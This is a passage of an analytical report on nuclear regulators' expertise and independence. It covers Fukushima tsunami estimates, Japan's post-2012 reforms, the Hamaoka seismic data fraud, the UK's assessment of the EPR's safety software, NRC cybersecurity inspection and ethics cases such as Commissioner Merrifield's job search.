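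Senior officials, who might need a new employer at 60, also had a financial reason to stay on good terms with the industry. Under a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven", retiring officials take well-paid jobs in companies that their ministry oversees. METI reported in 2011 that 68 of its former officials had joined power companies over about 50 years. One of them, Toru Ishida, ran the ministry's energy agency until 2010 and became an adviser to TEPCO a few months later. The figure of 68 covers the whole ministry and averages little more than one person a year, and it does not prove that anyone made a more lenient decision in the hope of a job.

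### How high could a tsunami be?

TEPCO built the first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground 10 metres above sea level. The pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood at only 4 metres. The plant's safety therefore depended on how high a tsunami could be, and estimates of that height rose over the years.

| Year | Estimated height at the plant | When the regulator knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 metres | At licensing |
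| 2002 | 5.7 metres | 2002 |
| 2008, from a repeat of a tsunami in the year 869 | Between 8 and 9 metres | 2009 |
| 2008, from a large earthquake off Fukushima | 15.7 metres | 7 March 2011 |

The tsunami that arrived four days after that last date was roughly 14 to 15 metres high at the plant.

NISA had its first good chance to act in 2002. A government body of earthquake researchers had just concluded that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate what this would mean for the plant. According to an internal TEPCO email that later emerged in court, the company's representative resisted for about 40 minutes, arguing that the science was unsettled, and NISA gave way.

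A stronger assessor could have changed this outcome. The researchers had published their conclusion, so NISA could have had a wave height calculated without TEPCO's cooperation, by commissioning a university or, from 2003, by asking JNES. When TEPCO finally had the calculation done in 2008, it got 15.7 metres. The company kept this from NISA for three years, but a regulator with its own analysts would have had a similar figure long before.

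By 2006, lack of knowledge was no longer the main obstacle. That year, a study group that included NISA, JNES and the power companies found that a tsunami higher than the ground at the plant could cut off all electricity. NAIIC established that NISA and TEPCO both knew of this danger from then on, but NISA did not order protection against it.

In 2009 a seismologist on one of NISA's advisory panels asked why TEPCO had left out the tsunami of 869, which had deposited sand far inland. TEPCO then told NISA that a repeat would reach between 8 and 9 metres. The pumps were at 4 metres, so recognising the problem required no expertise in seismology. The head of NISA's seismic review office later told the government's investigators that he had wanted the old tsunami examined. A superior told him not to do anything unnecessary, and another colleague warned him that he could lose his job, pressure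 that more expertise would not have removed.

### Expertise, independence or law?

NAIIC treated weak expertise as a cause of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. In its account, the companies knew more than NISA, so NISA let them shape the rules and delay the ones they disliked. The 2002 argument fits this account well, but the events of 2006 and 2009 fit less well because NISA had the facts by then.

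Others put more weight on the regulator's lack of independence. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* sums up the Diet commission's findings as long-standing collusion between regulators and industry. NISA, as part of METI, could hardly threaten the ministry's energy policy by closing a large plant. But the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was formally independent of METI and was supposed to double-check NISA's work, did no better. In 1990 it issued design guidance telling companies that they need not consider a long loss of all power, and a few years later it asked the companies to write the justification for that guidance.

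A third group blames the law. Before 2012, Japanese law gave NISA no clear power to make existing reactors meet new standards, and any preparation companies made for severe accidents was voluntary. The IAEA's 2015 account adds that several organisations shared responsibility for regulation and that it was not fully clear which could issue binding instructions. It also criticises the inspection programme as too rigid for inspectors to look into new problems easily.

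Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a think tank review, describes Japanese regulation as "homework style", in which the regulator sets an exercise, the operator completes it, and a pass is taken to mean that the plant is safe. It contrasts this with American rules, which it calls "objective-driven", meaning that they set goals. This overstates the difference, since the United States leans towards prescription. But the criticism of the homework style is fair, because officials who check a set exercise need to know only the expected answers and don't have to ask whether the exercise left something out.

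In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate people who had fled the accident. The majority reasoned that a sea wall based on the 15.7-metre estimate would probably not have stopped the tsunami, even if the government had ordered one, because the real tsunami was much larger than the estimated one and struck from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight doors and similar measures could have protected the equipment. The dissent seems stronger on the engineering, since a plant that keeps its emergency power dry can survive a flood that a wall does not stop. An assessor who understood both reactors and tsunamis might have thought of such measures in 2002.

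The three explanations also depend on one another, so more training alone would not have fixed NISA. Officials who cannot do a calculation themselves have trouble overruling a company that has done it. Even with that skill, they still need superiors willing to act and a law that makes the company comply.

### What the reforms changed

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. It brought together regulatory work that had been spread across several government bodies, according to its guide to reactor reviews, *実用発電用原子炉に関する審査業務の流れについて* (2023). Five commissioners run it, with a secretariat of civil servants. It is attached to the environment ministry, but the commissioners decide independently. A change in the law also let the regulator require existing reactors to meet new standards and made protection against severe accidents compulsory.

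The same reform bars the secretariat's staff from moving to government bodies that promote nuclear power. This "no-return rule" is meant to stop officials from worrying about their next posting when they make decisions. For the first five years, the law allowed exceptions for unavoidable reasons, taking account of the person's wishes and aptitude. NAIIC had asked for a rule without exceptions.

Another weakness of the rule is that its effect depends on whether "a body that promotes nuclear power" means all of METI or only its energy offices, since many of the ministry's offices have nothing to do with nuclear energy. The rule also doesn't stop METI officials from joining the NRA. In 2022 the three most senior posts in the secretariat all went to people who had started their careers at METI. This was partly unavoidable because the NRA had inherited much of its staff from NISA, but it shows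 how long a regulator takes to develop its own leaders.

In March 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES, which roughly doubled its staff to about 1,000. It has had around 1,100 in recent years. Analysts who had advised the regulator from outside now worked in the same organisation as its decision-makers. France made a similar change in 2025.

The NRA also opened a training centre in 2014 and later introduced formal qualifications in five fields: inspection, safety review, emergency response, radiation protection, and checks that nuclear material is used only for peaceful purposes. Staff progress from basic to advanced levels through courses and supervised work. Specialists can therefore build a career without changing ministries, which they could not do at NISA.

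An IAEA review mission in January 2016 found that the reforms had so far strengthened the regulator's independence more than its inspections. The reviewers made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. They told Japan to simplify its inspection law, give inspectors the right to enter any part of a site at any time, and improve their training. Until then, inspectors had worked largely from checklists, on a schedule set by law.

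Japan changed the law in 2017 and started a new inspection system in April 2020, shortly after IAEA reviewers returned to check progress. The NRA modelled it on the American Reactor Oversight Process and sent staff to the United States to learn how NRC inspectors work. Licensees now carry out the routine tests, while NRA inspectors choose what to look at and grade deficiencies using the same four colours as the NRC. This demands more of the inspectors, who could previously rely on a checklist.

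### Two early tests

The new system soon had some success at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a large TEPCO plant on the opposite coast. In early 2021, NRA inspectors visited at night and on holidays and found that TEPCO did not have adequate backup measures for broken intruder detectors. The NRA gave the failure its worst rating, red, and barred the company from moving nuclear fuel there until the end of 2023. Inspectors on the old timetable would probably have missed the failure. But the NRA's secretariat learned in September 2020 that a TEPCO worker had entered the control room with a colleague's pass, and did not tell the commissioners for about four months.

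The second case, at the Tsuruga plant, tested assessors. The Japan Atomic Power Company had to prove that no active fault ran under reactor 2. In 2020 NRA staff noticed that descriptions of rock samples in the company's latest documents did not match earlier versions, because the company had rewritten the descriptions. The NRA's minutes of 28 July 2021 list a progress report on its inspection into the causes, and its minutes of 5 April 2023 show the commissioners still discussing how to proceed after errors in the company's documents. In November 2024 the NRA rejected the company's application to restart the reactor, the first time it had refused a restart.

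The assessors caught the changes at Tsuruga by carefully comparing the new descriptions with the originals. This is evidence of competence, but the comparison was possible only because the company had already handed over the earlier version.

### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant is on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where scientists expect a very large earthquake. The company applied to restart reactor 4 in 2014 and reactor 3 in 2015. To do so, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the site could face, and the rest of the plant's design depends on this estimate.

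Chubu told the NRA that it simulated each possible earthquake 20 times under different conditions and used the result closest to the average, the "representative wave". According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had first picked the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others to make it appear closest to the average. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for an anti-nuclear group, also describes an older method, in which employees generated sets of 20 waves until one set produced a representative wave they liked.

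In September 2026, lawyers the company had asked to investigate reported improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments they examined. These practices began in 2012 at the latest, and management dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Executives had harshly criticised staff over delays, and Jiji Press' *「経営層が審査遅延を叱責」* (2026) reports that this contributed to a policy of not disclosing anything the NRA might question. The lawyers did not find that executives had ordered the fraud.

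The NRA learned of this from a whistleblower, not through its own review. In September 2023 it had approved the company's estimate of 1,200 gal (a unit of acceleration; gravity is about 980 gal), according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. The whistleblower contacted the NRA through a legal reporting channel in February 2025. The NRA questioned the company from May, and Chubu admitted the fraud in December, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. The NRA suspended the review that month, and AP (2026) reported in January that the NRA was scrapping the review.

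Once it had a tip, the NRA investigated well. It kept the inquiry quiet to protect the whistleblower and persisted even though Chubu's employees were overwriting data to hide what they had done. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NRA Chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka told reporters he suspected "malicious intent". In September, Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw both applications. But by then, assessors had worked on the case for more than a decade.

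The assessors knew enough about the subject to make a sound request for a more severe test. In May 2018, they asked Chubu to assume that an earthquake on one nearby fault could reach to within 5 kilometres of the surface, instead of the 8 the company had assumed. But they did not check how Chubu arrived at its answer. According to Kamisawa, Chubu says the request prompted it to start choosing the wave first.

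People still dispute how much the fraud lowered the estimates. Chubu Electric's *報告の概要* (2026), a summary of its March report, states that the company could not confirm the effect on the waves it selected. Yamanaka told the Diet of a reported understatement of 10 to 20 percent. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member, objected that this figure came from a single case and was neither the average nor the maximum. Even a 10 percent understatement could matter. Kamisawa gives the highest horizontal shaking from the nearby fault as 1,115 gal. If that were 10 percent too low, the true figure would be about 1,240 gal, above the 1,200 gal that the NRA had approved.

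### Could the assessors have found it?

Suppose unbiased simulations of an earthquake give an average peak of 1,000 gal, with a standard deviation of 150. (These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would involve more than the peak.) A company picks a wave with a peak of 850 gal and chooses 19 others with peaks around that value. The assessor receives the 20 waves, calculates their average and finds the representative wave close to it, as the company described. Rereading the file, however carefully, would not show the assessor that the company had chosen the waves this way.

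If the regulator runs 20 simulations of its own, their average has a standard error of 150 ÷ √20, or about 34 gal. That average should normally fall within 70 gal of 1,000, so the company's 850 would look very odd. A deception of 50 gal could pass as chance in one earthquake, but chance would be a poor explanation if the company's figures were too low by about that much in a dozen earthquakes.

The NRA would need to repeat only a sample of the assessments. If a fifth of the 225 were false, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At Hamaoka, more than nine in ten were improper. JNES used to run such cross-checks for NISA, and the NRA had absorbed JNES's analysts, so a lack of skill doesn't convincingly explain why the cross-checks were left out.

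After the problems at Tsuruga, the NRA told applicants in a notice, *Cases in which errors were found in materials related to natural disasters* (2023), that it reviews applications on the premise that they are accurate. This is reasonable for an honest company that makes mistakes, but it leaves assessors with little protection against a company that lies consistently.

Chubu's own controls failed for related reasons. In *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで*, a commentary on the lawyers' report, the software engineer Wakasugi (2026) notes that neither checks by experts from outside the department nor the internal hotline worked. Among other things, the lawyers blamed a system that was unlikely to expose fraud and a subject so specialised that others in the company could not supervise it.

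Tatsumi pressed Yamanaka about this in the Diet on 24 November 2026. He cited the lawyers' report as evidence that Chubu's staff had feared a cross-check by the NRA more than anything else, and that some of the fraud would not have happened if they had expected one. Yamanaka replied that the NRA was considering making companies keep important data traceable, but would not run cross-checks. This account comes from *規制委が独自解析を* (2026) in Shimbun Akahata, the newspaper of Tatsumi's party.

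Traceable records would help against the older method, because they would show the sets of waves that employees threw away. But they are weaker evidence than an independent calculation, since the company creates the records and Chubu's employees had already overwritten data. Even a few random cross-checks would also deter fraud, because no company would know which of its results the NRA would repeat.

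When Tatsumi then asked for a chart that accompanied Yamanaka's answer, a member of the NRA's staff used an AI tool to sharpen a blurred image. Shimbun Akahata's *公文書をＡＩで改変* (2026) reports that the first version the secretariat sent contained unreadable characters. The second showed acceleration instead of velocity on one axis, and its curves had a different shape from the original's. Tatsumi's office found the errors by comparing the chart with the one in the lawyers' report. Yamanaka apologised on 3 December and told the secretariat to check the accuracy of any document it prepares with AI.

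## How do regulators judge technology that their staff have never seen?

The NRA's assessors at Hamaoka were checking a kind of calculation they knew well. Regulators also have to judge equipment that nobody on their staff has worked with, such as the first computers to run a reactor's safety systems or the first reactor cooled by molten salt. The IAEA's method for finding competence gaps is less helpful here, because managers can't easily say how much knowledge a task requires if nobody has done it before.

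### Why software worries nuclear assessors

A reactor's protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they go outside safe limits. Designers install several copies of the system so that the reactor is still protected if one part breaks. This works well for parts that wear out, because they rarely wear out at the same moment. Software instead fails in situations that its programmers got wrong, so identical copies in the same situation will all fail at once, which engineers call common-cause failure.

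Even a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of a second system. As an invented example, suppose two systems each fail once in every 1,000 times the plant needs them. If the failures are independent, both systems fail once in a million times. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared fault, both fail about once in 10,000 times, or 100 times as often.

Testing cannot rule this out. A protection system can receive far more combinations and sequences of signals than anyone could try. Testers also tend to work from the same description of the plant as the programmers, so if the description leaves out a situation, the tests probably will too. Rare failures also take a very large number of tests to reveal. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 61 percent chance of passing all of 5,000 random tests (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) and a 0.7 percent chance of passing all of 50,000.

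If each test took ten minutes, 50,000 tests would take nearly a year. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion demands would take about three billion tests, or 57,000 years. Assessors therefore have to judge the design and how the programmers worked, as well as the test results.

### The British assessment of the EPR

The EPR is a large reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA wanted to build in Britain. Two computer-based systems would protect it, one as a backup to the other. HSE, whose nuclear inspectors later became ONR, examined the design before anyone had permission to build it.

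HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), a letter to the two companies, called the arrangement "overly complex" and warned that the problem could prevent approval. It compared the companies' reliability claims with those for Sizewell B, a British plant that also has a computerised protection system. The table shows how often each system would fail when needed, according to those claims and the ones the companies made after they changed the design.

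| | Main computer system | Second system | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR, as first proposed | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 (computer) | 1 in a billion |
| Sizewell B | 1 in 10,000 | Conventional hardware | 1 in 10 million, for the most frequent faults |
| EPR, after the changes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 (computer), plus a backup without computers | Not yet justified in 2011 |

The companies got their figure of one in a billion by multiplying the two separate claims, which is correct only if the systems share no weaknesses. HSE had reasons to doubt this. The same company had originally developed both systems, and they exchanged a lot of data. Less important systems could also send signals that affected the main protection system, which British practice does not normally allow.

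HSE could make these objections without finding an error in the software. Its assessors knew that international guidance treats one in 10,000 as the normal limit for a claim about a single computer-based system. They also knew that the EPR under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland had a hardware backup, which made it hard for the companies to argue that a backup was not reasonably practicable in Britain.

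The British, French and Finnish regulators (HSE, ASN and STUK) had each raised broadly similar issues in their own assessments, according to their *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). This makes it less likely that HSE's objection was one assessor's personal preference, although the regulators had been in contact and may have influenced one another. Nuclear Engineering International reported that HSE closed the issue in November 2010, after EDF and AREVA had agreed to install a hardwired backup.

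### What a specialist noticed

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) records the detailed review that followed. An engineer without a background in software would probably have missed several of its points.

For example, the companies planned to run some of their tests on a simulator. The simulator used a different version of the compiler (the program that turns engineers' code into machine instructions) from the one intended for the plant, so the tests would examine slightly different software from that in the reactor. The assessor asked for evidence that the difference did not matter.

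The assessor also traced where the signals came from. The two computer systems and the new hardwired backup were meant to be independent, but all three received some measurements through the same signal-processing equipment, parts of which used computers. A fault in that equipment could affect all three at once. The companies had to provide further evidence that it was good enough.

ONR also expects developers of such systems to provide "independent confidence building measures", which are checks on the finished software, separate from the evidence that it was developed carefully. They include statistical tests, analysis of the code without running it, and a comparison of the final machine instructions with the original code. EDF and AREVA were at first unfamiliar with the idea. The assessor wanted 50,000 statistical tests on equipment representative of the plant's, and the companies committed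 to at least 5,000. They also agreed to study how many more were practicable, and to look into running 50,000 on a simulator as research. The number of tests was still unsettled when the assessor finished the report.

A contractor did many of the detailed technical reviews under ONR's close supervision. ONR's own staff raised all the formal questions with the companies, decided which of the contractor's observations to pursue, and made the final judgement. ONR was acting as what the IAEA calls a "knowledgeable customer".

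The evidence for ONR's competence comes mostly from its own documents, and nobody knows what its assessors missed. But the companies lowered their reliability claims and added a safety system, which they would probably not have done if the objections had been easy to answer. The EPR was new to the assessors, but Britain's experience with computerised protection at Sizewell B and its research into reliable software had given them much of the knowledge they needed.

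### How the NRC trains cybersecurity inspectors

The NRC had to develop a new speciality after 2009, when it required plants to protect their digital systems from attack. It gave most of the inspection work to regional inspectors who already covered electrical systems and fire protection.

The NRC's *Cybersecurity Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2022) requires two courses, six study activities and two field activities. The NRC estimates that the eight activities take 120 to 136 hours, including only 22 to 24 hours in the field. Trainees spend most of the remaining time studying regulations, guidance and plants' security plans. In one exercise, they grade several real findings and compare their grades with the NRC's. In the field, they watch an inspection and ask an experienced inspector or a contractor how to tell whether a plant has configured its equipment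 securely.

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), the agency has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors with an average of about three years' experience. Some have more than six years, but eight have less than one. An earlier audit had warned that the programme would face staffing problems, as MeriTalk reported.

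Contractors supply much of the specialist knowledge. Until 2026, two inspectors and two contractors carried out each inspection, but now only one contractor takes part. The NRC's inspectors lead the work and are responsible for the results, and contractors may not speak for the agency. But an inspector who learned to judge security settings from a contractor may struggle to tell when the contractor is wrong.

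### Keeping up with a changing threat

To stay qualified, a cybersecurity inspector must take part in at least one cybersecurity inspection every three years and attend an annual meeting. The NRC's procedure allows each inspector about 35 hours for an on-site inspection, so one working week every three years could meet the practical requirement. The NRC updates its advanced course as technology changes but does not require qualified inspectors to retake it.

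Inspectors will also get less practice. In 2026, the NRC began inspecting each plant's cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, which cuts the number of inspections from 27 a year to 19. If the 24 inspectors share the work equally, each will take part in about 1.6 inspections a year, down from about 2.25.

The NRC's contract for specialist support could already fill some of the gap. It includes quarterly online training on subjects such as inspection techniques and digital forensics (working out from computer records what an attacker did), but the agency never asked the contractor to develop the sessions. The auditors attributed this to the contractor's scheduling problems, and recommended that the NRC set a timetable and record the sessions. This looks like a cheap improvement, since inspectors told the auditors they wanted more training and the contract already includes it.

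### Disputes over what the rules require

Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors identified 339 deficiencies in plants' cybersecurity. These involved 73 different controls (protective measures such as limits on who can use a computer). Cybersecurity produced more findings than any other part of the NRC's security inspections.

The figure shows that inspectors were finding problems, but some licensees blamed unclear guidance and inspectors who applied their own interpretations. For example, a plant might have to stop staff from connecting unapproved memory sticks to a safety computer. Its engineers might disable the sockets in software, while the inspector expects a physical lock. Both may work, and general guidance may not make clear which is sufficient.

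The auditors saw several such disagreements themselves when they watched an inspection at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania in 2025, so the evidence doesn't come only from licensees, who have an interest in blaming the inspector. Inspectors also asked for more examples of how colleagues had judged particular controls. The NRC had not updated its published examples of minor problems since November 2023, and it plans to withdraw them.

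The NRC tries to make decisions consistent by holding a forum after every cybersecurity inspection. Staff from headquarters and all the regions discuss the findings and may persuade the inspecting region to change or drop one. This is a good way to teach inexperienced inspectors, but few of them attend, often because they have other inspections to do. About 80 people are invited, yet only four inspectors voluntarily joined the forum on the Beaver Valley plant.

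Inspectors also lose time to poor preparation. The NRC should send its first request for documents at least 120 days before the visit, but it missed that deadline for 64 percent of the 109 requests that the auditors examined. Inexperienced inspectors may need this time most, because they have to work out which computers to examine. At Beaver Valley, the inspectors sent the last request before their visit on a Wednesday instead of the usual Friday. The plant's staff felt better prepared, and the inspectors identified possible problems early.

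Despite these criticisms, the auditors judged the programme "fundamentally robust and adaptive", citing its qualification training, the expertise of its staff and contractors, and its use of lessons from earlier inspections. The verdict reasonably describes how the NRC has organised the programme, but the auditors did not test whether inspectors miss weaknesses that a skilled attacker would find. The number of findings has fallen since 2022, which could mean that plants have improved or that inspectors are noticing less. Asking inspectors to find weaknesses planted in a copy of a plant's network would help to show which explanation is right.

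### Reviewing reactors with no track record

Reactors cooled by helium, liquid sodium or molten salt pose a broader problem than new software, because assessors in almost every discipline have to learn something. A fault studies specialist with 20 years' experience of water-cooled reactors knows what happens when the water boils, but in a molten salt reactor the important questions may be whether the salt freezes in a pipe or corrodes it.

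*The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), from the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, notes that new designs often lead to long reviews. It also warns that rules written for large reactors can cause delay and cost without a proportional benefit to safety. The NRC has to show that it is technically competent to judge these designs while meeting the fixed deadlines required by a May 2025 presidential order.

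The NRC has set up core review teams that stay with an application from beginning to end, which GAO said provides continuity. If reviewers changed every few months, the applicant would have to explain its reactor again each time, and one reviewer's questions could easily get lost. But when a team member resigns, the agency may lose the only person who understands part of the design.

Reviewers also start learning before the formal application arrives. Guidance that the NRC completed in March 2024 explains how developers can submit early papers, hold technical meetings and ask the agency to check whether an application is ready. The NRC can also review a single subject, such as a method of calculating fuel temperatures, before it sees the rest of the application.

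These talks let the agency find out which specialists it will need while it still has time to hire them. But the developer knows the reactor best and decides which difficulties to bring up. An assessor who first learns about a technology from the company selling it may adopt the company's idea of what can go wrong. Reviewers should therefore make their own list of possible faults early, as ONR advises its assessors to do before they read a safety case.

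New designs also tend to change during a review. GAO recommended that the NRC write procedures for managing the schedule when an application is incomplete. In April 2026, the NRC refused, because it expects such cases to be rare and would rather begin parts of a review before formally accepting the application. GAO still thinks the procedures would help. That seems right, because a team can waste months of specialist work on a part of the reactor that the developer later redesigns.

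### Help from laboratories and foreign regulators

The Department of Energy's national laboratories have experts and equipment that the NRC could not afford to maintain on its own. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, develops MELCOR, a computer program that simulates severe accidents. NRC staff use it to run their own calculations, so they don't have to accept the applicant's. But the program's accuracy depends on the experiments it is based on, and fewer have been done with unusual coolants. The laboratories also help reactor developers, so the NRC has to make sure that the people advising it have not worked on the same design for the applicant.

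The NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission agreed in 2019 to cooperate on reviews of advanced reactors, and ONR signed a three-way agreement with them in 2024. In 2022 the American and Canadian regulators published a joint report on Terrestrial Energy's method for listing the events that could start an accident in its molten salt reactor. This suits a joint review because the reactor's salt behaves the same way in both countries, and an incomplete list would undermine the safety analysis that follows. Each regulator still makes its own licensing decision under its own law.

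Joint work lets two small groups of specialists share rare knowledge, and gives each regulator someone to challenge its reasoning. It is less valuable if the regulators divide up the topics and trust each other's answers. The regulators that examined the EPR assessed it separately before comparing their concerns, which takes more work but makes it more likely that someone will notice an error.

### Reusing another agency's work

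In 2026, the NRC planned to speed up licensing by using information from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense had already tested or reviewed. The presidential order of May 2025 had required the agency to create a faster route for such designs and to concentrate on risks from their new civilian use.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh told a Senate hearing that if an Energy Department project has already tested a fuel, for example, the NRC would check whether the data meet its requirements and would not repeat the experiment, according to FedScoop. He promised a rigorous review with no skipped steps. Several senators were sceptical, and Nieh did not directly answer their questions about how the NRC would check that the data were valid.

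Nieh's example makes sense, because fuel tests can take years and repeating a good one would use up laboratory time and the time of scarce experts. But the NRC needs people who can tell whether an old test fits the new use. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Energy Department tested a fuel for six months at 700 degrees Celsius, and a company wants to use it for five years at 750. The test data may be accurate but can't show how the fuel will behave in its fourth year.

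Reusing another agency's conclusion is riskier than reusing its data. A military reactor at a remote base may have a different purpose, different operators and far fewer neighbours than a commercial plant. The Energy Department also promotes nuclear power. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s to separate regulation from promotion, two jobs that the Atomic Energy Commission had combined. If the NRC accepted the department's judgement on safety without being able to check it, the separation would be mostly formal. The NRC could reduce this risk by getting the original test records, choosing some results to recalculate, and publishing its reasons for accepting the rest.

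### Four ways to gain expertise

A regulator facing a new technology can train generalists, hire specialists, borrow them or learn from the applicant. The table compares the usual strengths and weaknesses of each.

| | Speed | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train generalists | Slow, often years before they can judge hard cases | Moderate, but takes up experienced colleagues' time | Strong, if the teachers are independent |
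| Hire specialists | Quick once they arrive, but few candidates exist | High salaries, and perhaps too little work between projects | Good, but a recruit may have worked for the applicant |
| Borrow specialists | Fast if an agreement is already in place | High per day, low if the need is short | Depends on who else employs or pays them |
| Learn from the applicant | Fast | Low for the regulator | Weak, because the applicant chooses what to explain |

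A regulator should probably begin by hiring or training at least one person who knows the subject well, because that person can then choose contractors, question the applicant and teach colleagues. ONR had such people when it assessed the EPR, so it could safely give much of the detailed work to a contractor.

Generalists are still important. An NRC inspector who knows a plant's electrical systems can see what would happen if an attacker switched off a particular computer, while a security specialist from a bank might not. The cybersecurity teams sensibly combine both kinds of knowledge, but the NRC has done too little to pass the contractors' knowledge on to its own staff.

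### When a regulator should decline to decide

Assessors can leave a question open when they lack evidence. ONR and the companies agreed to leave ten items out of the early assessment of the EPR's control systems, including the turbine controls and the detailed design of the hardwired backup. ONR had wanted that backup, but the companies had not yet supplied enough information to assess it. The assessor also declined to reach a conclusion on new control room displays and on "smart" devices, such as sensors containing small computers.

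ONR required the companies to resolve the most serious of these gaps before construction of the parts important to nuclear safety could begin. It assigned others to the future licensee, with deadlines such as the delivery of equipment or the first increase in reactor power. ONR could therefore say that the overall design looked acceptable without approving parts it hadn't seen.

A regulator can also reject a number without offering a better one. Nobody, including HSE, knew how often the EPR's software would fail, but HSE could reject the claim of one in 100,000 because the companies could not support it. The licensee has to demonstrate safety, so the regulator can withhold permission without proving that the plant is dangerous.

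The regulator should still be honest about the reason. If the applicant has not done the necessary tests, it has to do them. If the tests exist but nobody at the regulator understands them, rejecting the application as inadequate would be unfair. The regulator should say it needs more time or outside help, even if this means admitting it has missed a deadline.

While an inspector and a licensee argue about whether a safety computer at a running plant has enough protection, the computer stays in use. The regulator therefore has to decide whether the plant needs temporary protection, such as disconnecting the computer from a network, until someone can settle the question.

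## What stops staff from becoming too close to the companies they inspect?

The people who know a reactor best have usually worked for a company that designs or runs one, and many of them could go back. Regulators need their knowledge, so they can't avoid close ties to companies by hiring only from outside the industry. Ruth, the NRC trainee who came from a pump manufacturer, may recognise a badly installed pump because of her old job. She may also have friends at the manufacturer and want to work there again.

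This movement of staff between a regulator and industry, often called the revolving door, can weaken regulation in three ways. An official may go easy on a company in the hope of a job. An inspector who has had daily contact with a company for years may come to see problems as the company does, without expecting any reward. A former official may use friendships and inside knowledge to influence old colleagues. No single rule deals with all three. For example, a ban on joining the industry does nothing about an inspector who likes and trusts the people at the plant.

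### Hoping for a job

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law, forbids federal officials from acting on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they are negotiating a job with. Federal ethics rules apply even earlier, so an official who has sent a company a CV must already stay out of matters that affect it, which is called recusal. Since 2012, senior officials have also had to notify their ethics office in writing within three business days of starting job negotiations with a private employer.

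These rules apply only once the official and the company are in contact about a job, so an inspector who hopes that a licensee will offer one in two years does not have to declare anything.

Rules also cover inspectors' past employers. According to an NRC ethics summary, a question of impartiality arises if an inspector worked for the licensee in the year before the inspection. After that year, an engineer could in principle inspect a modification he helped design, though a sensible manager would assign someone else no matter how much time had passed.

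The NRC's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994) prohibit certain employees from owning shares and other securities of nuclear companies on a list that the agency publishes every year. The ban covers all senior staff and many others with regulatory duties, as well as their spouses and minor children, according to the NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions*. Employees who have to sell at a profit can defer tax on the gain, so they have less reason to delay selling.

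In a report covering October 2024 to March 2025, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) described 11 employees who admitted owning prohibited securities within the past year. In the cases it had completed, it found that the employees broke the rule, but it did not find that they had worked on matters involving those companies or gained much from the shares. The agency made them sell the shares. This is reassuring about the 11, but they all reported themselves, and someone using their position for profit would be less likely to do so.

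### Commissioner Merrifield looks for work

Jeffrey Merrifield was one of the NRC's five commissioners until 2007, when he left to join the Shaw Group, an engineering company with interests in nuclear power. The agency's inspector general investigated how he had looked for the job. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, later obtained hundreds of pages of the investigation file through a freedom of information request. The account below comes from POGO's *IG Found Former NRC Commissioner Merrifield Violated Ethics Laws*.

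Merrifield said he had set up a "firewall" to protect himself from conflicts of interest. Months before his term ended, he dropped it and began calling and visiting possible employers while still voting on NRC decisions. At an NRC conference in 2007, he asked a licensee's chief executive why the man had not contacted him with a job offer. Dale Klein, then the NRC's chairman, considered this "possibly inappropriate".

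When no offers came, Merrifield asked the chief executive of Exelon, the largest American nuclear utility, to recommend him to the Shaw Group and General Electric. The chief executive did so, and Merrifield later asked him what pay to request.

In the two months before he accepted the Shaw Group's offer, Merrifield cast two votes that could have benefited companies he was discussing work with. One approved China's purchase of AP1000 reactors, in which the Shaw Group had a financial interest. The other changed the criteria for emergency cooling systems in a way that would help Westinghouse, in which the Shaw Group held a 20 percent stake. According to POGO, he disregarded the advice of the NRC's general counsel in casting these votes.

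The inspector general also found that Merrifield took part in 27 final decisions that could have benefited licensees or their contractors. Merrifield had not taken effective measures to prevent a potential conflict during his last two months, the inspector general concluded. He had arranged to tell his staff orally when he was recusing himself, but did not give them a list of the companies concerned. One of his staff told investigators that Merrifield wanted to keep his job search private. The possibility that a written record would become public was "a major reason for not documenting his recusal".

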